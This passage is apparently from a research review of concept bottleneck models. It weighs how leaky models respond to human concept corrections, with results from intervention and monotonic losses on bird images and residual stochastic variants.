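The intervention loss reduced the average full harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019. However, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054. Adding the monotonic loss reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Label accuracy hardly changed, but both versions predicted the concepts slightly less accurately than the model with neither loss.

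The researchers counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point, so the percentages of harmful orders include even tiny rises. A harm of 0.0054 nats lowers the probability of the right species by only about 0.5%, as a geometric average over the photographs.

The benefits are just as small. After training with the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the probability of the right species by about 0.2%, so these models evidently depend very little on their concepts. Even the most informative of the 80 lists left about 60% of the uncertainty about the species, so most of the 78% accuracy must come from the unnamed values. A model that ignored its concepts completely would have no intervention harm and a monotonic loss of zero, so low harm is worth little unless corrections also bring a clear benefit.

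Corrections looked much more useful in Espinosa Zarlenga's own bird tests. Those tests used class-level labels, which may explain much of the difference, although the models and concept lists also differed.

Another way to avoid harm is to update the unnamed values too. In the hospital example, the correction would have worked if R had changed along with the fever. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from October 2026 and co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, does this with learned covariances. On the birds with 22 class-level concepts, its model was more accurate than a concept embedding model after the first few corrections, but slightly less accurate after all of them. The theorem of Verghese and colleagues assumes the unnamed values are fixed, so it doesn't cover this design.

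### Which claims survive

Espinosa Zarlenga's central claim still holds. When the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack, a model that can't use that information will be less accurate than it could be. Whether this makes leakage "necessary" depends partly on how leakage is defined, since he counts a separate side channel as leakage. Someone who uses the term only for extra information inside the concept values could accept his argument and still want those values to be free of it.

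His claim that leaky models can respond well to corrections also still holds, as does the case for using the intervention loss to improve the result once every concept is correct. His explanation of why localisation should follow from it is still a hypothesis.

Sufficiency and localisation are not an adequate test of whether leakage is benign. Verghese and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge this by every sequence of corrections a person might make, not only by the final state. Espinosa Zarlenga also did not establish that a well-trained leaky model is as interpretable as a leak-free one. The shared top weights can't support that claim, and neither the intervention loss nor the monotonic loss limits how much of an answer comes from unnamed values.
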